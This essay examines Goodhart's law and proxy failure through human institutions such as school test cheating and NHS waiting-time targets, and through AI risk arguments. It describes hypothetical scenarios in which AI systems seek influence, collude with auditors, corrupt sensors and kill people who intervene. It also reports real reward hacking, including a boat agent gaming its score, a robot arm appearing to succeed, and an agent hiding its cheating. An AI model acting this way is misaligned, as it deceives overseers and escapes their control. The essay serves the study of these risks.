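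Influence-seeking systems would be hard to remove once they existed. If developers gave more power to systems that seemed trustworthy, seeming trustworthy would become the best way to gain power. Lance Armstrong and Volkswagen are real precedents for gaining an advantage by seeming trustworthy. Christiano also conjectures that people would have to automate the search for such systems, and that the automated inspectors might come to seek influence too.

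The last step is the most speculative. During a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, some automated systems fail, the disruption makes others fail, and influence-seeking systems no longer gain anything by behaving well. A reader objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and would therefore police one another. The reader added that every world leader could launch a coup tomorrow, but that doesn't make it likely. Another reader replied that many Chinese military commanders had become warlords in the same period without much coordination. That example shows that a wave of betrayals doesn't need a central plan, but not that AI systems would expect to gain from one.

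### Later scenarios

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Christiano describes a society that is much better at correcting its mistakes. Early on, an AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt its communications so that everything looks fine. People respond sensibly by penalising systems for any fraud discovered later, auditing the auditors, and installing more cameras and sensors.

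This works for years, but meanwhile the AI systems learn to avoid anything that would ever lead to a report of trouble, and the economy becomes too complicated for people to understand. People train other systems to warn them, but can no longer tell real warnings from false ones. In the end, the reports remain perfect while machines corrupt the sensors and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

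The fraud and collusion in Christiano's scenario come from real companies. Christiano adds the idea that AI systems learn to game the repairs too. People notice every early case, as they did in the stories about institutions, but each correction trains the systems to leave less evidence. Baker and colleagues observed a small version of this in an experiment where an agent learned to hide its cheating.

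A reader asked Christiano why, in the story, no inspection system would earn a reward by exposing the plan. He answered that the plan would have to involve processes that people could not understand even after somebody pointed out the dangers, and that this was one way the story was more pessimistic than his usual expectations. He had already placed the story among the worst 10% to 20% of cases for technical difficulty, though he thought society would probably respond less competently than it does there. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said the most likely kind of risk is a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains.

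Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, put more weight on competition. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch imagined software that automates management. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another and form a "production web" that needs no human workers. Because these companies sell people cheap goods, it is hard to prove harm under competition law. Countries with strict rules also lose business to countries with loose ones. Eventually the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humans die out.

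Critch told the story several times with different details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers, and in another, the banks automate too. The ending stays the same because competitive pressure doesn't depend on who takes which step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there no matter who is in front.

Pressure to cut costs and competition between regulators already exist, but Critch's scenario also depends on companies that can operate without people. Christiano asked why the AI system running a company would keep producing while its shareholders ran out of food and oxygen, if it really served them. Critch replied that boards would tell their systems to check in less often because rivals had already done so, and that each board would wish the others would stop. This explains a loss of oversight better than it explains extinction, since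 suffocating shareholders would have a very strong reason to reach an agreement.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), the fullest scenario of this kind, argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and people have money to spend mainly because their work is useful. If AI systems did nearly all the work, companies and governments would have much less reason to care what people wanted, even if every AI system followed its instructions. Goodhart's law is secondary to this argument, but the paper adds that where institutions already reward harmful results, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively.

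The main real-world example is the *rentier state*, a country whose government depends less on taxpayers because it has income such as oil revenue. Such governments can more easily ignore their citizens. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and still is, so existing institutions may survive the change. However, Norway still needs Norwegian officials and soldiers, while the state in the scenario needs neither.

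Kulveit and colleagues expect the problems to reinforce one another. Companies can use their wealth to influence politics and culture, as the tobacco industry did for decades. If the state replaces lost wages with payments to everyone, people come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Many governments eventually restricted smoking, though, so tobacco is a mixed precedent.

One 2026 response, *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, adds that an AI system's decisions may look most objective in the fields that are too complex for people to check. Another, *Memetic Capture* (2026), starts with culture and argues that social media algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions. It cites only a 2014 book chapter for this, which is weak support for such a large claim.

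Jedlička (2026) gives the most critical response in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that in these scenarios every feedback loop makes things worse and society slides into disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects conflict, and points to the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 and the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023. Europe, China and the United States may also take different paths. This is a fair criticism of any scenario that claims to be a forecast. But it doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Resistance might also fail because, as Kulveit and colleagues argued, governments could use AI to stop unrest before it spread.

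### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson answered Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). Economists have long studied the *principal-agent problem*, in which a principal, such as a landowner, relies on an agent, such as a steward, who has different interests and whose work the principal can't fully observe. The agent can use this to earn extra income, called *agency rents*, and the principal may get less than they wanted. Hanson argued that nothing in this research predicts that more capable agents would cause a disaster.

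Hanson found it plausible that losses from poor oversight grow roughly in proportion to what the agent produces. Suppose a steward produces 100 for a landowner, who loses 10 of it. With a more capable steward who produces 200, the landowner might lose 20, and so keep 180 instead of 90. The landowner would end up worse off only if the loss rose from 10 to more than 110. Hanson took Christiano to be predicting something far worse than that.

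According to Hanson, the research shows that delegation is harder when agents can hide more, when results are noisy, and when agents are hard to replace or can easily coordinate. It has not shown that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are typically modest. Hanson also asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse with abler advisers, and suspected the opposite. He concluded that anyone who thinks AI is radically different has to argue for that view. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, an interview from September 2019, he added that concrete signs of trouble would appear before it was too late.

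Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed principal-agent research in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), and asked Christiano whether his scenario required enormous agency rents. He said it did not, because ordinary rents would be enough to make AI systems rich as a group, and people would then have a competitor for the first time. Unless there was a conflict, people might well be better off in absolute terms, as he thought Americans were because of China's rise. But they would have a smaller share of influence over the future. For example, if human wealth tripled from 100 to 300 while AI systems accumulated 2,700, people would own a tenth of the total.

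Principal-agent models don't cover what agents do with their earnings. Carlier and Davidson give the example of an agent who buys a gun with the money and later shoots the principal, a harm that doesn't count as an agency rent.

Christiano's reply answers Hanson's objection, but it weakens the connection with the stories about gamed institutions. In those stories people got worse goods or more rats, and the extortion and theft in Part I sound like similar harms. If people instead become richer and lose only their share of influence, a nail factory is a poor illustration of the danger. Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's reading of the original essay was reasonable. Ben Garfinkel, another researcher, apparently read it the same way. He pointed out that since the industrial revolution people have used more and more proxies, and pursued them harder, while life has kept getting better. One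 historical trend can't rule out a reversal, but it includes the proxies that worked, which the stories leave out.

Hanson's evidence has gaps too. Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, so the research offers very little evidence about people who delegate to something cleverer than themselves. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out nasty surprises. Daniel Garrett, an economist Carlier and Davidson consulted, said the research "should not be understood as saying" that perverse outcomes cannot happen. The research also relies on courts, but Stuart Armstrong argued in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* that we can't count on institutions to detect and punish powerful AI agents. Carlier and Davidson replied that people would stop using AI systems they could not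 hold to an agreement, but a reader pointed out that people might carry on if the losses were small and the benefits large.

Carlier and Davidson concluded that existing research provides little evidence either way. They thought new models could estimate the rents AI agents would earn, since complex tasks would raise those rents and competition between easily copied systems would lower them. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) takes up the idea and argues that economists have already defined several of the deceptive strategies that worry AI researchers.

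Hanson is therefore still right about the burden of argument. If economists have hardly studied weak principals, their work can neither reassure anyone about AI nor support Christiano. Carlier and Davidson suggest looking at rulers whose guards killed them. Historians could count how often regents and guards betrayed the people they served, and check whether the abler ones did so more often. That would be a better test than asking readers to imagine a child monarch.

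### Testing Part I

A scenario becomes more than a story when its author explains how each step causes the next, what early signs to expect, and what would show that it isn't happening. Part I explains the causes well but is weak on early signs. Its AI systems pursue the appearance of prosperity, among other goals, so growing prosperity fits the scenario as well as visible trouble does. The 2021 story has the same weakness because it predicts a lack of alarming reports.

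One way around this is to use a measure that nobody is trying to improve, as readers did when they judged the Soviet Union by life expectancy instead of output. Suppose a city lets AI systems run its police force and rewards them for lowering recorded crime. If recorded crime fell but an independent survey of victims showed no improvement, that would support Part I. If the survey also showed crime falling for years as the systems became more capable, that would count against it.

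Kulveit and colleagues propose monitoring signs such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of new laws. These would show how much people rely on AI but not whether they could reverse that reliance, since a company can delegate a decision and still be able to take it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence together with the permanent loss of any realistic way to restore it. By this definition, a government that handed a service to AI systems and later took it back against their operators' wishes would be evidence against the scenario.

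By late 2026, AI systems provide good evidence for the first steps of Part I. Coding agents have learned to pass tests without doing the work, and researchers, including Gao and colleagues, have begun to automate the judging. Attempts at repair have had mixed results. Baker and colleagues could fix the bugs in their tests, but they could not eliminate the cheating by penalising it.

There is much less evidence about whole societies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies how real conversations with chatbots can disempower users. To connect this to the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, it hypothesizes that people who work with AI assistants might produce work that no longer reflects human values and still outcompete people who work alone. That would be an early form of Part I, and researchers could look for it by comparing the work of the two groups.

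The later steps of the scenario, in which people can no longer fix the proxies that govern them, remain conjecture. The fact that they haven't happened yet is only weak evidence against Christiano, who thought people might have only a short time in which they could still act. If the warning signs may come only about a year before the takeover, waiting for them is a risky way to test the scenario.

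## Whether the examples are cherry-picked

In the spring of 2022 John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, used the example of a portable air conditioner to argue that people overlook serious flaws in products and will overlook them in AI too. When readers disputed his physics, he published a prediction and tested it in his apartment. A claim about cooling a bedroom is easier to test than a scenario about a whole society, and hardly any of the other stories in this debate have faced a test that their teller announced in advance and could fail.

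### One hose or two

Wentworth's *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* (2022) begins with a search for air conditioners on Amazon. The best-rated new model averaged 4.7 out of 5 stars, and only 4 of its 104 reviews gave it one star. But it had only one hose running to the window, which Wentworth considered a major flaw.

An air conditioner moves heat from one stream of air to another. A two-hose machine draws in outdoor air through one hose, heats it and blows it out through the other, so indoor and outdoor air never mix. A one-hose machine takes in air from the room, cools some of it and blows it back, and sends the rest out of the window as hot air. This slightly lowers the pressure in the room, so warm outdoor air leaks in through gaps around the house. Buyers feel the cool air in front of the machine, but few of them blame the machine for the warm air coming in elsewhere.

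The star rating is a proxy here, and the true goal is a cool home. Wentworth concluded that companies have no economic reason to fix a flaw that most buyers miss. His other examples included business software that sells because managers like its dashboards. He thought regulation only moves the problem to a regulator, who can miss the same things, and that waiting doesn't help because a hidden flaw doesn't become obvious with time. He was answering people who expect slow progress in AI to leave time to notice and fix problems. A very capable AI would optimise much harder for looking good than any company can, and he feared a world that looked wonderful but wasn't.

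Paul Christiano agreed that people might paper over problems with AI even if they had a long time to fix them. He did not agree that the air conditioner was an example. The exhaust is usually much hotter than the air outside, so each bit of air that leaves takes away more heat than its replacement brings in. He estimated the share of the cooling that a one-hose machine loses in this way as

(outside − inside) / (exhaust − inside).

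If it is 90°F outside and 80°F inside, and the exhaust is at 130°F, the loss is 10/50, or 20%. Christiano estimated the loss in practice at 25% to 30%, which many people might accept for convenience. He also objected that Wentworth had believed a clever argument that contradicted what a lot of customers reported, without even exploring the conflict.

Some of the measurements Christiano cited had problems of their own. Wirecutter, a product-review site, found little difference between the same machine with one hose and with two, but it measured the temperature only within six feet of the machine. The official American efficiency ratings allowed for leaks but gave 80% of the weight to a test at 83°F outside and 80°F inside, where warm air leaking in makes hardly any difference. Wentworth saw the ratings as another case of a flaw hidden behind a good number. Christiano thought they were a little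 generous to one-hose machines but basically reasonable, since people rarely use a cheap portable machine in extreme heat.

### What the test measured

In *Preregistration* (2022), Wentworth planned to fit a cardboard second hose to his one-hose air conditioner, run it with and without that hose on a hot day, and compare how much cooler the room was than the air outside. He predicted with 80% confidence that this gap would be at least 50% larger with two hoses, and raised his confidence to about 90% after he found the problem with the official ratings. His median guess was that the gap would double. Christiano expected it to grow by 33% to 43%, because a machine that stops losing a quarter of its cooling ends up with a third more.

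Wentworth reported the outcome that June in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*:

| Fan | Gap with one hose | Gap with two hoses | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20.6°F | 22.7°F | 10% |
| High | 18.7°F | 22.2°F | 19% |

The second hose helped much less than either of them had predicted, and Wentworth said so in his first paragraph.

He had also measured the room with the air conditioner off, when it was still 13.1°F cooler than the air outside, probably because neighbouring rooms kept it cool or it had not had time to warm up. The air conditioner therefore did not cause most of each gap in the table. Including this large baseline difference in both numbers makes the cooling in the two cases look more similar than it was.

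Wentworth then used the indoor temperature from this control run as his baseline. On high fan, the machine had cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and by 5.1°F with two, so the second hose nearly doubled the cooling, which matched his median guess. But he had done the control run in the evening, when it was 82°F outside, and the other runs at 85°F to 88°F. One reader corrected for this by subtracting 13.1°F from each gap in the table. This gave a gain of about 60% on high fan and 30% on low.

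One day's readings give a gain of 10%, 19%, 30%, 60% or nearly 100%, depending on the fan and the baseline, and Wentworth's 50% threshold falls within that range. Only the 10% and 19% figures come from a method he had fixed in advance. He warned readers to be suspicious of the new analysis and said he would keep count of how often he threw out a result in this way. He was right that the original measure was poor, but he would probably have looked less hard for its faults if it had shown a 60% gain.

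The corrected figures are also very uncertain. A reader who had run similar experiments with fairly expensive equipment said his own measurements were accurate only to about 1°C, or 1.8°F, which is most of the 2.6°F that Wentworth was trying to measure. The same reader pointed out that a building takes about a day to respond to a change in temperature, so each run should have lasted longer than that, but Wentworth's took about an hour or less.

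Christiano said the experiment hardly changed his mind, but a discussion of humidity in the comments led him to raise his estimate of the loss to between 35% and 40%. By the conversion he had used before the test, a second hose would then give a gain of 54% to 67%, which is above Wentworth's threshold. Christiano still thought the original post had exaggerated.

Wentworth said the main lesson was that whatever measure people choose will fail to capture what they meant it to, especially on the first attempt. His own test is a decent example of this, but not of Goodhart's law, because the temperature gap was a bad measure even though nobody was trying to increase it.

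### Whether buyers wanted a second hose

Some readers thought the temperatures didn't matter. One of them, who had designed consumer products, said that the one-hose machine had done its job by bringing the room down to about 66°F on a hot day, which is colder than most people like, and saw no reason for anyone to pay more. This reader was annoyed that Wentworth had chosen a new analysis and kept his conclusion. But the room was at 68.9°F in the control run with the machine off, so the experiment is weak evidence that the machine could adequately cool a room that needed it.

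Other readers had better evidence. One had known about two-hose machines but bought a one-hose machine because it was cheaper, he needed it during a hot spell, and he had to move it every day, which is easier with one hose to unhook. He added that a second hose needs another fan, more ducting inside the machine and more space in the window. Wentworth had counted only the price of the hose, about $20 on a $300 to $500 machine. Another reader found that only 3 of the 694 portable models at a large Dutch online shop had two hoses. People there need an air conditioner for only a few days a year, so they may not care much about efficiency. A third reader noted that Wentworth had searched Amazon, which favours convenience. The most efficient systems need professional installation, and people don't usually buy them there.

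These objections concern Wentworth's actual claim, that consumers would not choose one-hose machines if they understood the problem. Temperature measurements can't show whether that is true. His best evidence came from the consultation on the official ratings, in which manufacturers seem to have suggested that one-hose machines might not be viable if the ratings fully counted the leaks. If so, the companies expected better-informed customers to choose something else. But companies tend to exaggerate how much a new rule will harm them. A direct test would be to explain the leak to some buyers but not others, and compare what they buy.

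### What a hand-picked example is worth

Before the test, Wentworth conceded that the air conditioner "was cherry-picked". Even if he was right about it, he wrote, it would not be strong evidence that the world is full of unnoticed flaws. But if even his hand-picked example was wrong, that would be "a nontrivial chunk of evidence against" his view. Barnett's complaint about the chimpanzee and the golden retriever was also about selection, but Wentworth said how much selection weakens an example as evidence.

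A *likelihood ratio* makes this precise by dividing the probability of a result if a hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The further the ratio is from 1, the more the result should change someone's mind.

The numbers in this illustration are invented. The hypothesis is that serious unnoticed flaws are common in consumer products. If it is true, someone who searches for a good example has a 95% chance of finding one that survives checking. If it is false, the chance is still 80%, because there are millions of products to search. An example that survives therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, and one that fails has a ratio of 0.05/0.20, or 0.25.

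Compare this with a product picked at random. Suppose that 30% of products have a serious unnoticed flaw if the hypothesis is true and 3% if it is false. A flawed product now has a ratio of 10, and a sound one has a ratio of about 0.7. Somebody who started out 50% confident in the hypothesis would end up here:

| How the example was chosen | Confidence if the flaw is real | Confidence if it is not |
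|---|---|---|
| By searching for a good one | 54% | 20% |
| At random | 91% | 42% |

A hand-picked example can count heavily against the hypothesis but can hardly support it, and the reverse is true of a randomly chosen example.

The table assumes that people can tell whether the flaw is real, and Wentworth's test was too rough for that. Suppose such a test shows a gain below 50% in 60% of cases where the flaw is real and in 90% of cases where it isn't. A gain below 50% lowers confidence in the hypothesis only from 50% to 48%, so Wentworth was entitled to keep most of his belief. But a gain above 50% would have raised confidence only to 53%, so a success would have been weak evidence too.

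Wentworth also argued that such flaws can't be very rare, or he would not have found one. This is the weakest part of his case, because anyone who looks through enough products will find a bad one even if bad ones are rare. The argument's strength depends on how many products he considered before he settled on the air conditioner, and he doesn't say.

The same reasoning applies to the stories about institutions. With thousands of large American companies to choose from, a writer could find a fraud as spectacular as Wells Fargo's even if fraud were rare, and ten such cases would not be much better evidence than one. The cobra story did not hold up, but that is weak evidence about how often bounties backfire, because the people who tell it almost certainly chose it for being a good story. Its failure would count heavily against them only if they had chosen it as their best-supported case.

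### Every classroom in Chicago

One famous story of cheating by teachers comes from Stratfield, an award-winning school in Connecticut. In 1996 a testing company found up to five times as many erasures on the school's answer sheets as on those from other schools in its district, and 89% of the erasures had changed a wrong answer to a right one. Stratfield could serve as another good illustration alongside the nail factory. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), studied a whole city to find out how common such cheating was.

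The researchers had every Chicago public school pupil's answer to every question in the yearly reading and mathematics tests. Their estimates cover more than 35,000 classrooms from 1993 to 1999. They looked for two signs of cheating by teachers or other staff.

One sign was a jump in scores that did not last. If a teacher corrects the answer sheets, the pupils' scores rise that year, but the pupils know no more than before, so their scores hardly rise or even fall the next year. Jacob and Levitt ranked each classroom's gains from 0 to 1 against all the others and calculated

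(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)².

A class that ranked at 0.95 one year and 0.05 the next would score about 1.8. A class with a very good teacher might also rank at 0.95, but with average gains the next year it would score only about 1.15.

The other sign was an unusual pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry might fill in the same run of correct answers for many pupils, so Jacob and Levitt looked for blocks of identical answers that were unlikely to arise by chance. They also looked for pupils whose answers matched one another's too closely, especially on particular questions, and for classes that got hard questions right but missed easy ones.

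Some honest classes will have highly suspicious answers or an extreme jump in scores by luck. But the two signs were almost unrelated among classes that probably had not cheated. Jacob and Levitt used those classes to estimate how often both signs would occur together by chance, and counted only the excess. As an invented example, suppose that 50 classes in 1,000 have highly suspicious answers, and that 3 of those 50 should also have an extreme jump in scores by chance. If 14 do, the excess is 11 classes, or 1.1% of the 1,000.

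An estimated 1.1% to 2.1% of classrooms cheated on any one test, depending on how strict the criteria for suspicion were. Between 3.4% and 5.6% cheated on at least one of the four tests in a given year.

To check the method, they shuffled real pupils into imaginary classrooms and found no cheating. They also altered answers themselves, and the method often missed the changes. When they corrected six answers for half of a class, it detected this less than 60% of the time. It wrongly flagged an equally successful honest teacher only about 2% of the time. The true rate of this kind of cheating is therefore probably higher than their estimate.

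The best check came in 2002, when the school system let them retest more than 100 classrooms under supervision a few weeks after the normal test. The classes they most suspected had gained 28.8 points in reading since the year before, about twice the city's average. On the retest that gain shrank to 12.6 points. Classes with large gains but normal answer patterns kept their full reading gains. Randomly chosen classes kept most of their gains, so the retest can't explain the drop in the suspected classes. In *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2003), a separate account of the experiment, they add that the data showed many ways to improve the method.

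Chicago also increased the pressure partway through the period. From 1996 it put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it held back pupils who failed. In classes well below average, where these rules mattered most, the two policies raised the chance of cheating on a given test by about 0.4 and 0.65 percentage points, from a base of 1.1%. Classes well above average showed no significant change. This is some of the best evidence from any institution for premise 2, that pressure separates a proxy from the true goal. It compares people under more and less pressure, and the researchers did not choose the classrooms for their results.

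It also shows how misleading it would be to treat Stratfield as a typical school. Even if the true rate were three times the estimate, around 85% of Chicago's classrooms would have had no serious tampering in a given year. But the figure leaves out milder forms of gaming. Jacob and Levitt excluded teachers who filled in blank answers at random at the end of a test, which seemed to be quite common, and they could not count those who spent the year drilling pupils for the test. The estimates for securities fraud and Soviet plan fraud have the same limitation.

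### Waiting times in English hospitals

The National Health Service (NHS) in England is a useful case because researchers who studied its targets reached seemingly opposite conclusions. From 2001 the government published a rating of up to three stars for every NHS trust, the kind of body that runs hospitals or ambulances. The ratings depended largely on a few key targets, and chief executives of trusts that did badly could lose their jobs. One target was that patients should spend no more than four hours in an accident and emergency department.

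Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, examined this target in all 155 English hospital trusts between 2003 and 2006. They checked whether hospitals had neglected work that the target did not measure, or made their waiting times look better than they were. Waiting times improved dramatically, and they found no evidence of any of the harmful side effects that people had predicted, a result that a collection of stories about gamed targets would leave out.

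*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) had already collected much evidence of gaming in the same health service. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within the four-hour target. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring. Another target required that emergency patients wait no more than 12 hours for a bed, and hospitals met it by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

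Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found signs of "corrected" response times at a third of the services. A graph of the times should fall away smoothly, but at some services it had a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after. In the worst case, an eye department in Bristol met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

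The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kelman and Friedman studied one target, so their question didn't cover the eye patients or the ambulance times. It did cover the ambulances queuing outside hospitals, but a practice limited to a few hospitals or a few weeks may not show up in data from 155 trusts over several years. Documented cases, meanwhile, can't show that a practice is common. Bevan and Hood returned a verdict of "not proven" on whether most of the health service was honest. In the studies they cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed a target, but these studies covered different targets, and nobody had audited the figures systematically.

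The share of surveyed patients who said they had spent less than four hours in the department rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05. The official figure for 2004/05 was 96%. Hospitals were not trying to raise the survey figure, so its rise suggests that waits really did get shorter. The official figure was probably too high, although some patients may have misremembered how long they waited.

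The clustering of waits just below the limit is harder to interpret. An article on VoxEU, an economics site, shows an obvious spike just under four hours in data from 2011 to 2013. Staff who altered the times could account for some of the spike, but so could doctors who hurried to see a patient after three hours and fifty minutes, which is what the target was for. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) examined how emergency doctors responded to the target, and their title indicates that they thought patients benefited.

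The rest of the United Kingdom did not adopt the star ratings, so it offers a comparison. By March 2003, England reported almost no patients who had waited more than a year for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Wales also had the eight-minute ambulance target, but without a star rating, and its services continued to meet it only about half the time. The pressure clearly moved the reported numbers. In a shorter article, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006), Bevan and Hood wrote that nobody would want to return to the waiting times before the targets, and they proposed better auditing and less predictable measurement. The King's Fund's *Have targets improved NHS performance?* likewise reports that people credit the regime with cutting waits faster than elsewhere in the country.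 Bevan helped develop the star ratings, which may have made him kinder to them but also makes his evidence of gaming more convincing.

The English case partly supports both sides of the argument about AI risk. Officials pressed hard for better results on a crude proxy, some people gamed it, a few patients suffered terribly, and most patients probably got faster treatment. A writer could report only the gaming and the harm, or only the faster treatment, without saying anything false.

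People have already begun to simplify the 2006 paper's findings. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Christopher Hoods research on results targets cited*, a news item about an article in the *Guardian*, the paper found that managing by targets "always creates gaming". The paper did not find this, and its range of 7% to 33% leaves out most organisations. People dropped Goodhart's "tend to" in much the same way. Lines, in a commentary on a study of a similar target at four hospitals in New Zealand, writes that gaming appears to be "both endemic and endlessly creative". Gaming at those hospitals matters because they handled more than a quarter of the country's emergency visits, but a study of four hospitals can't show that gaming is endemic everywhere.

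### From anecdotes to a theory

Another response to the charge of cherry-picking is to explain why the examples should resemble one another, as Yohan John and three colleagues attempted in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They call it *proxy failure* when a proxy and a goal diverge, and argue that a single process causes this in offices, brains and animal populations.

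In their theory, a *regulator* has a *goal*, or behaves as if it had one, and rewards or selects *agents* according to a *proxy*. In Hanoi, the regulator was the colonial government and the agents were the people who brought in rats. Among peafowl, the regulator is the population of females, the goal is healthy offspring, and the proxy is the male's display. Agents don't have to be conscious, but they must have more than one way of producing the proxy. The regulator's feedback then favours whatever raises the proxy, including methods that do nothing for the goal. Under this pressure, the proxy and the goal diverge unless something in the system prevents it.

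The examples are the weakest part of the article. It opens with the Hanoi rats, and says that when the bounty ended, people released their worthless animals and the number of rats surged. This is how the cobra story ends, and the evidence that it happened in Hanoi is weak. The article's long table of examples also includes the cobra effect, citing Siebert's book. The table lists cases in which somebody had already invoked Goodhart's law or something like it, so it could not have included a target that worked.

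Even if every story in the table were false, the theory could survive, because a system that rewards a proxy would still favour easy ways of raising it. But the theory would lose any support for the claim that proxy failure is everywhere, since that is a claim about frequency.

A more serious worry is that the theory may fit any outcome. Its defenders can say that the pressure was too strong when a proxy fails, and that something held the pressure back when it doesn't. To test the theory, researchers have to identify the restraint beforehand and check whether it works. Jacob and Levitt's data allow something close to that. A teacher whose class contains two grades has to give two tests with different answers, which makes cheating harder, and cheating was 65% less likely in such classes. Teachers who supervised their own pupils' tests could cheat more easily, and were about 50% more likely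 to do so. The theory predicts both results, although Jacob and Levitt explained them with ordinary economics several years before anyone proposed the theory.

John and colleagues claim less than their opening suggests. Their abstract opens with Strathern's sentence, which allows no exceptions, but then says that the failure is often only partial. In an interview published by the University of Bonn (2023), the team said that the pressure need not make a measure useless, and that much of their work is about what limits it. On this reading, the English waiting-time target is an ordinary case, in which the pressure was real and some gaming occurred, but the measure still gave patients some information.

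The journal printed the article with about twenty commentaries. One commentator welcomed the attempt but thought words such as "goal" and "agent" were misleading when applied to both physiology and economics, and suggested treating proxy failure as a feature of systems that adapt through feedback. Another thought universities were in a worse state than the article described, with different groups' bad measures making one another worse. A third noted that institutions often adopt numbers because they distrust personal judgement, which can be unjust or corrupt, and that the numbers then become corrupt in a different way. Most of the stories miss this last point because they compare a gamed target with the goal it was supposed to serve, while the practical choice is usually between the target and an official's opinion.

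## What examples from AI systems add to the human stories

Most of the stories about institutions depend on someone's account, such as a health official's report of a rat farm. Researchers who test an AI system can record everything it does, run it again and change one detail at a time. They have now observed many systems gaming their rewards, so writers on AI risk may no longer need stories like the one about the nail factory.

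### The boat race and Krakovna's list

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% more on average than human players.

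OpenAI's boat-racing example has become as standard in machine learning as the nail factory is in stories about institutions. Laidlaw (2025), *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk about preventing such failures, treats it as an example that must be included. The boat is much better evidence than the nails that such failures happen, because OpenAI named the game, explained the scoring and published a recording. But OpenAI's post also says that imperfect proxies "often" work well, which people who retell the story tend to omit.

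OpenAI suggested that a little human feedback might have kept the boat on course. The next year, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on human judgements of its performance. The arm learned to hover between the camera and the target, so it only appeared to reach the target.

In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, merged several people's lists of odd behaviour by learning systems into a public spreadsheet of 30 examples, with a form for submitting more. She checked that each system had met its stated objective without doing what its designer wanted, since many submissions might be merely surprising. By 2023 the list had more than 70 examples.

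Krakovna found that people who heard one example often replied that the designer could just close the loophole. A list of fifty examples made that reply less convincing, because each loophole looked obvious only in hindsight. The list is fair evidence against the reply, since its examples come from many designers and kinds of task.

The list can't show how often AI systems game their reward functions, because people submit only the cases where it happened. Fifty entries could come from a hundred reward functions or a hundred thousand. The list's growth doesn't show this either, since it depends on how many people know about the submission form.

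People who had machine examples still used human ones. When Google DeepMind (2020) explained specification gaming to a wider audience, its post began with King Midas and a student who copies answers before turning to AI systems.

### The tanks and the drone

In a story people have told for decades, the US Army trains a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network classifies the researchers' photographs perfectly but does no better than chance on the army's. Somebody then notices that the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

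Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, looked for the original experiment and concluded in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that it probably never happened. Versions of the story differ on the decade, the army and the number of photographs. In the version the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published in 1992, the tanks were photographed in sunshine and the empty forest under cloud. In another, somebody developed two rolls of film differently. Whenever a version cites a source, the citations soon lead to another retelling rather than to the experiment itself.

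Branwen thinks the story grew out of a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered raising at a talk in Los Angeles in the early 1960s. The talk was about a network that detected tanks, and Fredkin suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right, and the researchers who probably gave the talk were using a processing step that removes overall brightness.

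In a newer legend, which appeared in a 2017 article, a network meant to distinguish wolves from dogs had learned to look for snow. The researchers had actually trained a bad classifier on purpose, to test whether people would notice the flaw.

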